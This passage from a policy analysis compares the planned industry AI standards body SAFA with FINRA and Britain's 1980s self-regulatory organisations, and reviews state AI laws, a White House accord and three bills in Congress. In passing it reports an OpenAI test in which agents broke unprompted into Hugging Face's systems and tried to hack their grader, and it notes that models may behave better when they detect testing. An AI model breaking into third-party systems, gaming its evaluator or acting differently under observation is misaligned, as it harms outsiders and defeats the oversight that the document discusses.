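The word "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic announced the February change on its website and explained it at length, but the announcement never uses the word "pause", so a reader who did not know the old policy could have missed what the company had given up. The statement is also hard to reconcile with the Future of Life Institute's ranking, in which Anthropic came first, because the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, signed the statement. Both judgements could be right, since Anthropic came first with only a C+.

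Anthropic's defence rests on what its competitors would do, and some of the most important ones are among the Forum's other five members. The members could in principle have promised to pause together, but the Forum has published no such promise. Such a promise might raise antitrust problems, because rival companies would be agreeing to hold back their products. If it were voluntary, a company could also escape it by leaving, as with the British life insurers' first commission ceiling.

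## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and its American model

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which would set common safety standards for AI developers. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers must belong to FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. According to press reports, SAFA would start with voluntary standards and no government supervisor.

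### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects them and punishes those that break the rules. It dates from 2007, when an older brokers' body merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange, but American finance has relied on such organisations since the 1930s. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, says FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, funded by industry fees.

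Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, counts 12 public governors and 10 industry governors on FINRA's board. A public governor must have no material business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must have a current or recent association with one. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, requires a majority of the governors to be independent.

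FINRA drafts its own rules, but the SEC has final authority over them. For a substantial change, FINRA publishes a proposal for public comment, and the SEC decides whether to approve it, often within a few months. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules itself. Britain's SIB lost a similar power over the SROs in 1989.

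When FINRA finds a violation, it can fine the firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. The SEC can also pursue a broker directly, which gives FINRA a reason not to neglect a case.

A broker cannot escape FINRA's oversight by resigning, because a firm that left would have to stop trading securities. Companies that want to sell shares to the public can choose between stock exchanges, and so between rule books, but brokers have only one body to join. Compulsory membership also protects careful firms, because no competitor can undercut them by staying outside. Because Congress set up the arrangement, rival brokers can agree on standards of conduct through FINRA without breaking antitrust law.

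### From Lawfare to the White House

On 29 April 2026 Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed a similar body for AI in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every large developer to join an industry body with binding rules. The agency would recognise the Frontier Model Forum, which Thomas called "already a proto-SRO", as that body. The rules would cover only the gravest dangers, such as biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and AI systems acting on their own.

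In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation. Google's was closest to Thomas's plan, adopting FINRA's structure and calling the new body a "FARO". Anthropic suggested using financial measures to decide which companies the rules should cover, and OpenAI wanted to build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre.

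The companies had a practical reason to want settled rules that summer. Anthropic had to switch off a newly released model, Fable 5, after the Commerce Department placed it under export controls. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, and Thomas thought neither side saw this approach as a success.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, took up the idea in an essay on 14 July, calling for an American-led body, under federal supervision, to test the most powerful systems before release. He told Axios that he wanted it running by the end of the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes his view that its funding should be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", to pay for technical talent and computing power. Days later, Bloomberg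 reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a plan for an independent AI regulator, modelled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan at the end of July.

The plan met opposition from other technology companies. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, advised President Trump against such a body. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also publicly questioned new AI rules. A draft executive order then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says it lacked support inside the administration, while the Chinese journalist 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the delay to Zuckerberg's and Huang's public opposition. Both accounts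 could be true, since the two men's objections may have weakened support for the draft. The White House reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

By then the companies were already talking to one another. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that their discussions began before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a slower pace of development. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) asked AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. One of his two main reasons was a recent OpenAI safety test in which a swarm of the company's agents broke, without being asked, into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. The agents also tried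 to hack the system that was grading them.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. Nine days later The Information reported the plan for SAFA. On 29 September the White House gathered technology executives, and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms of the meeting as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

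### What SAFA would do

Few details of SAFA are official. OpenAI has confirmed that the three companies are working on a standards body and that the idea came from Hassabis's proposal. The details about its name, timetable, functions and lack of government oversight all come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Most other coverage repeats that account, and Stan notes that her own outlet had not verified it. The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but there was no public sign of a launch by early December.

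According to these reports, SAFA would:

- support testing by outside organisations before a company releases a model;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- turn the promises that each company has already made into specific practices;
- set the qualifications that independent auditors need.

Making past promises specific could be the most useful of these functions. For example, a company may have promised to check whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, but not said how it would check. SAFA could specify which tests to run, how long before release to run them, and which results call for stronger safeguards. Outsiders could then compare companies and see whether any had lowered its standards.

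Rules on incidents could set how soon a company must report an event like the attack on Hugging Face, and to whom. The Frontier Model Forum's members already warn one another in confidence, so the value of a new rule would depend on whether anyone outside the industry saw the reports, which none of the published accounts covers.

SAFA may struggle to find enough qualified auditors to certify. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the right skills, and that training more could take longer than many expect. If SAFA set high qualifications, companies might not find enough auditors, but a certificate would mean little if the qualifications were low. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire auditors. These companies may therefore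 have to choose auditors before SAFA can certify any.

The choice of leaders will be some indication of SAFA's independence. According to 李, the working group has discussed several people for its senior posts, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. They had not contacted everyone on the list, and some may no longer be candidates.

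Two possible scientific advisers have the expertise but also ties to the work SAFA would oversee. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Beth Barnes runs METR, a non-profit that tests AI companies' models and might want SAFA to certify it as an auditor. Christiano would probably not qualify as a public governor under a test like FINRA's, though an adviser does not need to meet that standard.

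### What the companies have not settled

The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing for the government. Some members of the group think CAISI lacks the resources to keep up, and would supplement its work with further tests. Testing by SAFA could fill a gap, but the two bodies might duplicate each other's work or reach different conclusions about the same model.

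Which developers would be members is also undecided. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models reached a level of capability that SAFA itself would define. Thomas wanted to keep this decision away from the industry, because existing members gain from drawing the boundary to suit themselves. His plan would initially cover any developer with a model trained using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, and would let the government supervisor change that threshold.

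Nobody has reported what SAFA could do to a company that ignored it. 信報財經新聞's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* describes SAFA's standards as voluntary. On present information, SAFA therefore differs from its model, FINRA, on nearly every point that gives FINRA authority over brokers.

| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokers | Undecided |
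| Government supervisor | The SEC | None at launch |
| Approval of rules | By the SEC, usually after public comment | No outside approval reported |
| Board | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Not reported |
| Funding | Industry fees | Not reported; Hassabis wanted mostly industry money |
| Penalties | Fines, repayment, suspension, permanent bars | Not reported |
| Appeals | To FINRA, the SEC, then federal court | Not reported |

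An example from Thomas's April article shows what the missing powers would do. Suppose that a company's new model scores above a set level on a test of biological knowledge. Under a body like FINRA, it would go like this:

1. The company must run a further set of tests and submit the results before release.
2. If the results are poor, it must add safeguards or hold the model back.
3. If it releases the model anyway, the industry body can suspend the model and fine the company.
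4. If the industry body does nothing, the supervising agency can go to court.

SAFA could write the first two steps into its standards. It would have no legal power to carry out the third and no agency to support it in the fourth. A company that ignored a bad result would risk embarrassment and, if SAFA has members, perhaps the loss of its membership.

### The case for an industry body

Thomas's main argument is that if every developer had to meet the same safety standard, none would lose business by meeting it. Without a common standard, a company that spends more time on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors it needs for the next model. He cites Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, and says competitive pressure also led OpenAI to cut the time it spent on testing.

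This is a good argument for a compulsory body but a much weaker one for SAFA, because a company that found the standards too expensive could leave or never join. Three companies can remove the pressure they put on one another, but they would still face competition from Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers.

The second argument is that an industry body can afford the right staff. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. The Frontier Model Forum's entire second-year revenue of $3 million would pay for three. Salaries for 200 would total $200 million a year, or about $17 million for each of a dozen developers, which is small for companies whose models cost billions of dollars to train. Staff on loan from the companies could also bring knowledge that no outsider has, such as how a particular training method tends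 to go wrong.

Speed also matters, because a safety test can become useless within months once most models pass it. Anthropic had this problem with its quick tests of biological knowledge. Under rules like FINRA's, an industry body could replace an outdated test immediately and the supervisor could object afterwards, whereas a test written into a statute would stay until Congress changed it.

Thomas also argues that an industry body would bring corporate influence into the open. Technology companies already shape AI policy through private lobbying. Under his plan, they would have to publish their proposals and answer public comments. However, this openness comes from procedures that the SEC imposes on FINRA, and no similar procedures have been reported for SAFA. Without them, companies could draft the standards in private and go on lobbying as before.

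His July article adds a newer argument. After the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so any federal regulator may change course when the White House does. The president could not dismiss the board of a private body, and Thomas would give its members staggered terms of more than four years. This would give some protection, but the supervisor in his plan approves the rules and the budget and can veto new board members, so a determined president would still have many ways to apply pressure. Thomas would limit the supervisor's edits to certain subjects and let the courts review them.

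In principle, Congress could give an ordinary agency industry funding, high salaries and quicker procedures. Thomas accepts this but says Congress has never done so, while it has repeatedly set up supervised industry bodies, including for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. His case therefore depends on a judgement about what Congress is likely to pass, which a serious AI accident could change.

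### Capture

An industry body that writes its own members' rules may write weak ones. Thomas admits this danger but says every form of regulation faces it, including the present system. That does not show that all forms face it equally, and he seems to have taken the danger more seriously as he worked out the details of his design, which changed in several ways between April and July.

| | April proposal | July proposal |
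|---|---|---|
| Industry seats | One for each member company | Elected by all members, perhaps after a transition |
| Independent governors | Some, with the supervisor's approval | A majority of two or three |
| Funding | Fees from AI developers | A levy on companies that supply computing power |
| Supervisor | A new agency | An agency built from part of CAISI |

Each of the first three changes makes it harder for one company to get its way. If every company had a seat, each could send someone to defend its own interests, but an elected governor needs votes from rival companies. Thomas would require majorities of both the industry governors and the sitting independents to choose independent governors, so neither group could fill those seats alone. Under the levy, no developer could threaten to withhold a large part of the budget. If SAFA's three founders instead funded it equally, it would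 lose a third of its income if any one of them left.

Thomas also expects members to want strict enforcement against one another, since a rule may be much more expensive for one company than for its competitor. This argument has some merit, but companies can also share interests. They might all prefer a low standard for incident reports, for example, because they all have incidents to report. Thomas relies on the supervisor to deal with that problem. It could demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write its own if the industry's was inadequate.

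An AI body might have only a dozen members, which would give each of them much more power within it than a typical broker has within FINRA. But officials and journalists would also find it easier to watch a dozen companies than 3,000.

### Smaller and open developers

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. In a blog post on 13 September, he accepted the need for guardrails but, according to The Straits Times, objected to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Gomez has an interest of his own, because Cohere competes with the companies he criticised. According to 李, some people in the industry share the worry and think SAFA could keep competitors, particularly developers of open models, from helping to set the standards.

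Thomas replies that the cost of compliance will not keep anyone out of a business where a single model costs billions. He also points to public comment, which gives new companies and their investors a chance to object. The cost argument holds for a company building a rival to the largest models, but it is weaker for smaller developers if a threshold falls over time or if customers start to expect SAFA's approval for models that pose little danger.

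It also does not answer Gomez's question about who writes the rules. In Thomas's July plan, companies that deploy open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, would follow the supervisor's rules and have no part in the industry body. The supervisor would test these models at public expense and keep a register of those it had cleared. Anyone offering one to the public would have to declare, under penalty, that they had not weakened its safeguards. This would burden small companies less than making each one pay for its own tests, but the largest developers would have influence that open developers lack.

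Foreign companies would have no vote either. American cloud services could offer a closed foreign model only after the industry body had certified it. Thomas defends this partly on security grounds, since some tests require clearances that foreign nationals cannot obtain. He accepts that a determined user could still reach an uncertified model. SAFA could not impose the cloud rule by itself, because that would take legislation.

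Other developers may follow different standards. In August the Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 120 members, proposed its own guidelines, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Competing standards would weaken the charge that SAFA is a cartel, but they would make it easier for a company to pick the rules it liked best.

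### FINRA's contested record

FINRA's critics can point to its own history. In 1994 economists found that dealers on the Nasdaq market, which FINRA's predecessor owned and was supposed to police, rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more when it could have been an eighth. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares paid an extra $125. The SEC responded by requiring more varied boards, with seats reserved for the public.

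FINRA also missed Bernard Madoff's huge fraud, and later set up an office for whistleblowers. The SEC missed it too, so the case does not show that direct government supervision would have worked better. Critics also say that FINRA is not open enough about its work, and that it has a conflict of interest because it can spend the fines it collects. People under investigation have less protection against self-incrimination than they would in a government case.

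Thomas treats these faults as lessons for a new body, since Congress could write better rules on fines and openness from the start. He adds that the SEC has compared the model with alternatives and consistently found that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh its weaknesses. The SEC knows FINRA better than anyone, but it has a stake in the outcome, because it would have to take on much of FINRA's work if the model were abandoned. Its finding also concerns bodies that it supervises, so it is not evidence in favour of a body without a supervisor.

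### Private power and antitrust law

American courts restrict how far the government can hand its powers to private groups. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, an industry body's binding rules cannot take effect without government approval, and some courts have suggested that the government must also be able to edit those rules. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A body with the power to take an AI company's model off the market would raise the same issue, so Thomas would have the supervisor approve every rule and be able to enforce the rules itself.

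SAFA would mostly avoid this problem, because its voluntary standards would not rely on government power. But it might violate antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The companies can probably agree on how to test for dangerous capabilities without much legal difficulty, but agreeing to delay products or slow research would be much riskier. Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

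Congress could give SAFA binding powers and protect its members from antitrust claims, but only if a public authority supervised it. Without legislation, SAFA could operate independently, but it would have little power over its members and would have to avoid the agreements that would slow development most.

Thomas suggests a temporary way round this. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government organise industry for national security, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and exempt it from antitrust law. The body could then write testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and federal agencies could buy AI only from companies that followed them. This would give companies that wanted government contracts a strong reason to comply without forcing them to join. But the plan needs a willing president, and the White House had let its own draft order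 stall.

### A supplement to public oversight

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, wrote for the Roosevelt Institute in September 2026 that industry bodies of this kind can only supplement public oversight. Thomas's plan partly fits this view, because he wants a public supervisor that can change the rules, punish companies and discipline the industry body itself. But the industry would still write most rules and conduct most inspections, so the supervisor would need enough skilled staff to notice when that work was poor. At first, SAFA would also have little to supplement, because there is little public oversight of AI outside a few states.

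Several other critics doubt that AI companies should have this role. Stan reports that Bill Gates considers self-regulation insufficient and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has criticised it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom. But he observes that Anthropic was leading that race while it prepared to go public, and he does not want its chief executive to set the pace for everyone else. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public concern, and that these bodies may not solve the problem. SAFA's founders and subjects would overlap with the Forum's, so SAFA would need to show early that it could do something the Forum cannot.

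Amodei soon asked for more than an industry agreement. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a controlled pace for the most advanced models. Anthropic had already begun to work with embedded evaluators voluntarily. A standards body could help with the first three elements by defining a good assessment or audit. The limits on speed are harder to leave to voluntary agreement, because the leading companies would lose the most from them and any company that stayed outside would have the best chance to overtake those companies.

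## How the British and AI bodies compare

The British SROs worked under an Act of Parliament that made it a crime to do investment business without authorisation and allowed SIB to withdraw recognition from an SRO that did its job badly. No American law gives an AI industry body a comparable position, but some states now regulate the developers themselves, and Congress is considering bills that would go further.

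### The state laws

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. As Brookings points out, California chose to require disclosure rather than restrict what models can do. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims.

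New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

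These laws may have effects well beyond the three states. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard. KPMG (2026) also thinks the laws could become a national standard in practice, but warns that the federal government may challenge or override some of them.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory disclosure as the right starting point for AI because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. SIB's first rule book supports this view, since it needed constant amendment. But a company can satisfy a disclosure law by accurately describing weak safeguards. British investment firms at least had to follow rules that somebody outside the firm had approved.

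### Auditors by the end of December

The White House accord contained no dates when Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed it in September. On 3 December the six companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls.
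- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It also aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

None of this is legally required, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported after the signing that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

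The deadline for companies to hire auditors falls a month before the deadline to have the standards that the auditors would check. An auditor could use that month to learn how the company works, but could not yet judge whether it complied. Companies will also choose their own auditors. A leading accountancy firm audited Maxwell's companies and knew about the practices in the pension funds, but did not stop them.

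### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would give the federal government real power over developers. Hashim and colleagues find that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) |
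| Who would test models | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| What a developer would need before release | No binding federal safety standard, though the government could block a dangerous model | To meet safety standards set by the government | Government approval, in effect a licence |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also let CAISI, the government's testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would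 start only after 18 months, which would be July 2028 if the bill became law on 1 January 2027.

Any of these bills could fail. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. The SAFE AI Act text that its sponsors released on 2 December is only a discussion draft. The parties also disagree about whether federal law should override state AI laws. The original FRONTIER Act of July had Republican sponsors and aimed to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and its former Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft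 that would have let the government block unsafe models but overridden state AI laws.

Developers are trying to influence the laws that would govern them, as City firms did in the 1980s. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make a dangerous release harder for the government to stop. Industry influence is therefore a problem for statutory regulation too, because companies can weaken a statute before it passes.

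Opponents of self-regulation are better organised than they were in Britain, where consumer groups struggled to follow the insurers' technical arguments. A coalition letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked Congress to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards and to make independent audits compulsory. FAR.AI, which tests models, signed the letter even though it had received a grant from the Frontier Model Forum's safety fund. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs was blunter, saying "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

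Britain's Parliament legislated to give industry bodies a role in regulation, but Hashim and colleagues describe no such role in any of the three bills. SAFA might still have a role under FRONTIER or MONITOR, since both depend on private testers and SAFA plans to set qualifications for auditors. But the new regulator could equally well set those qualifications itself.

### The bodies side by side

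| | British SROs, 1988–2001 | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA, as reported by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to bind firms | Yes, under the 1986 Act | None, apart from a restriction on how members use shared warnings | None at launch; standards would be voluntary |
| Compulsory membership | Partly. A firm needed authorisation but could choose its regulator | No | Undecided who would join; no legal duty |
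| Number and size of firms | More than 10,000 memberships in 1991, from one-person advisers to large insurers | Six very large companies | Undecided; three very large founders |
| Funding | Members' fees | Members' fees; revenue of $3 million in its second year | Not reported |
| Board | Practitioners, with some independent members | One director from each member company | Not reported |
| Body above | SIB, and the minister above SIB | None | None at launch |
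| Inspection | Visits, and returns that firms filled in | None | Undecided whether SAFA would test models itself |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None published | Not reported |
| Compensation for victims | An industry scheme paying up to £48,000, and redress from firms | None | None reported |

The SROs failed despite having far more formal power than either AI body has or plans to have. This is discouraging for a weaker body in the same circumstances, but the circumstances differ in at least four ways, some of which favour the AI companies.

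### A few giants instead of thousands of small sellers

An AI body need not be as short of money as FIMBRA, whose 7,126 members, most of them small, could not afford its compensation bills. Such a body might have a dozen members that could easily pay for good inspectors. If it employed 200 engineers, it would have about 17 for each developer. FIMBRA would have needed almost 120,000 staff to match that ratio, although an AI developer needs much more watching than a high-street adviser.

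An AI body would find discipline harder than the British bodies did. When FIMBRA expelled a small adviser, the expulsion affected few people besides the adviser's clients. But Prudential's refusal to join the PIA put the whole project in doubt, and every member of an AI body would be at least as important to it as Prudential was to the PIA. Taking a leading model off the market would also disrupt all the businesses that relied on it. British regulators facing this kind of choice tended to hesitate, as the Department of Trade and Industry did over Barlow Clowes.

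The small number of merchant banks did help the Takeover Panel, but those banks also advised bidders in one deal and targets in the next. AI developers never change sides like this. They may disagree about which of them a rule should burden most, but they would all gain from lighter duties on developers.

The contrast in size can also be misleading. Many of the British failures involved big firms, including the life insurers that LAUTRO fined and the bank that owned Morgan Grenfell. AI may also come to have small sellers, who would alter open-weight models and offer them to the public. If such models became dangerous enough to need close regulation, the body responsible would face a problem like FIMBRA's, with many operators that it would struggle to keep track of.

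The small number of developers makes self-regulation more promising for AI when the body has to inspect firms, but less promising when it has to punish one.

### Harm that money may not repair

The British system could fail for years and still compensate for much of the damage, because a person with a mis-sold pension had a contract with a known firm and a loss that an actuary could calculate. Firms eventually paid £11.8 billion in redress, which punished them far more than the fines did.

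SB 53 addresses a different kind of harm. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* quotes the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers "serious injury to more than 50 people" or damages of $1 billion. The people hurt might never have used the company's product. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems when Hugging Face was not buying a service from them. In the worst cases, no payment would restore what victims had lost, and the damage might exceed what the developer could pay.

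A slow regulator is much more dangerous in these conditions. The pensions review started years late and most victims could still get their money back, but a late review could not reverse the harm from an engineered epidemic.

The penalties for AI developers are also weaker because they do not include redress. New York's maximum fine for a first violation would be 0.2 per cent of one year's revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest companies. The liability rules in the SAFE AI Act would restore some of the pressure that redress put on British firms, provided victims could show which model had harmed them and the developer could pay.

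Outsiders harmed by AI may, however, complain sooner than the customers of British financial firms did. Most victims of pension mis-selling did not know that they had lost anything. A company whose systems have been attacked usually has security staff and lawyers, and so resembles a rival bidder who goes straight to the Takeover Panel. This argument is much weaker for AI help with a biological weapon than for break-ins, because such help might leave no trace until someone used the weapon.

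Developers also have reason to want their competitors to be careful. A single AI disaster could bring emergency restrictions on the whole industry within days, whereas a life insurer could profit from mis-selling for years before anyone totalled the losses. But this motive is probably weaker than the fear of falling behind, which helped persuade Anthropic to drop its promise to pause.

Self-regulation is less promising for AI because some of the harm could be irreversible. A body without legal powers can do little before an accident, and redress cannot repair the worst accidents. The British experience of redress still applies to ordinary losses, such as the cost of cleaning up after a break-in.

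### No settled test of safety

In 1988 a competent adviser knew that a teacher should normally stay in the teachers' pension scheme, and SRO officers could later check firms' sales files against existing rules.

Nobody can yet grade an AI model with the same confidence. Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, could not settle whether a model was dangerous. A model might also behave better if it recognised that it was being tested, a problem that does not arise with pension files. Ziosi and her co-writers describe an "evidence dilemma" in which rules that come too early may entrench ineffective policies, and rules that come too late may leave society exposed to serious risks. They want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

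This uncertainty strengthens Tebbit's argument that practitioners understand their business better than officials do. That advantage hardly mattered for pension opt-outs, because the relevant knowledge was simple and critics outside the industry had it too. Knowledge about AI is scarce and much of it is inside the companies developing it, so their engineers would probably write better tests than a legislature would.

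People in the AI industry would not necessarily be the right ones to decide whether a model had passed a safety test. Without an agreed standard, outsiders cannot easily tell an honest judgement from a convenient one. British savers misjudged the insurers' figures for charges, and AI tests are much harder to understand.

There are also few independent experts, and the companies hire them. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has moved to OpenAI. Neither move is improper, but each leaves one fewer expert outside the companies to check their work.

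An auditor needs no advanced science to check whether a company ran the tests it promised, reported an incident on time or quietly changed its framework. LAUTRO's record is discouraging even for these simpler duties, because it took four years to issue a warning that was easy to write. The unsettled science strengthens the case for having an industry body develop tests, but weakens the case for having it judge its members' results.

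### Competition across borders

Anyone who sold pensions in Britain needed British authorisation, so a careful pension seller did not have to compete with foreign firms that could lawfully ignore the Act. City firms did, however, worry about losing international business.

An American AI body would have no authority over Chinese developers, and users anywhere can download open models. Governments are not close to filling this gap. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that international meetings have turned from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption. Members of a voluntary body could therefore object that any expensive standard would help foreign competitors. They would sometimes be right, and outsiders would find it hard to tell when.

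Governments face the same difficulty. Congress cannot inspect a laboratory in China, but unlike SAFA, it can control what companies sell in the United States. An industry body could in principle admit foreign developers without waiting for a treaty. SAFA does not seem to be planned that way, since Hassabis proposed an American-led body and Thomas would give foreign companies no vote.

British finance also crossed borders. Barings lost its money in Singapore, and Peter Young hid investments behind companies in Luxembourg. In both cases British regulators depended on information from abroad or from the firm itself. AI regulators would have the same weakness on a larger scale.

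International competition makes self-regulation less promising for AI, mainly where the standards would slow development. A limit on how fast models may improve would directly cause members to fall behind foreign rivals. But better protection against theft helps a company stay ahead of those rivals, and a common format for incident reports takes up little of its time.

### What one country's history can support

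The five SROs were closer to one trial of self-regulation than to five, because they worked under the same Act and the same supervisor in the same decade, and the same change of government ended them. Their members also sold some of the same products, so a single bad incentive could cause trouble in several SROs at once.

A scandal at an industry body is weak evidence that industry bodies are worse than state regulators, because both have scandals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that industry bodies have a 90 per cent chance of a major scandal within ten years if they are worse, and a 60 per cent chance if they are not. Someone who starts out 50 per cent confident that they are worse should become only 60 per cent confident after seeing such a scandal. The mis-selling of PPI under the FSA, a state regulator, is a good reason to keep the second figure high.

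LAUTRO and SIB defended secret commission, which shows that industry bodies can protect their members' interests at customers' expense even under a statutory supervisor, though not how often they do so.

One country's experience can also disprove a general claim. IMRO's dealings with Maxwell show that closeness to the market does not guarantee vigilance, in AI or any other industry. The long failure to correct the SROs' monitoring shows that a supervisor with legal powers may not use them in time.

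Predictions about SAFA need more care because they depend on why each SRO failed. If an SRO failed despite having the power to inspect, for example, there is no obvious reason to expect a body without that power to do better. But lessons from SROs that failed because they lacked money or had too many firms to watch may not apply to a body with a dozen rich members.

British history is least useful for deciding whether SAFA would be better than no body. Parliament replaced the SROs with a single regulator that already had staff, funding and a plan. The alternative to SAFA in the United States is currently a few state laws and a voluntary accord. A weak industry body might improve on those or give Congress an excuse to leave them as they are.

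## Warning signs and design features

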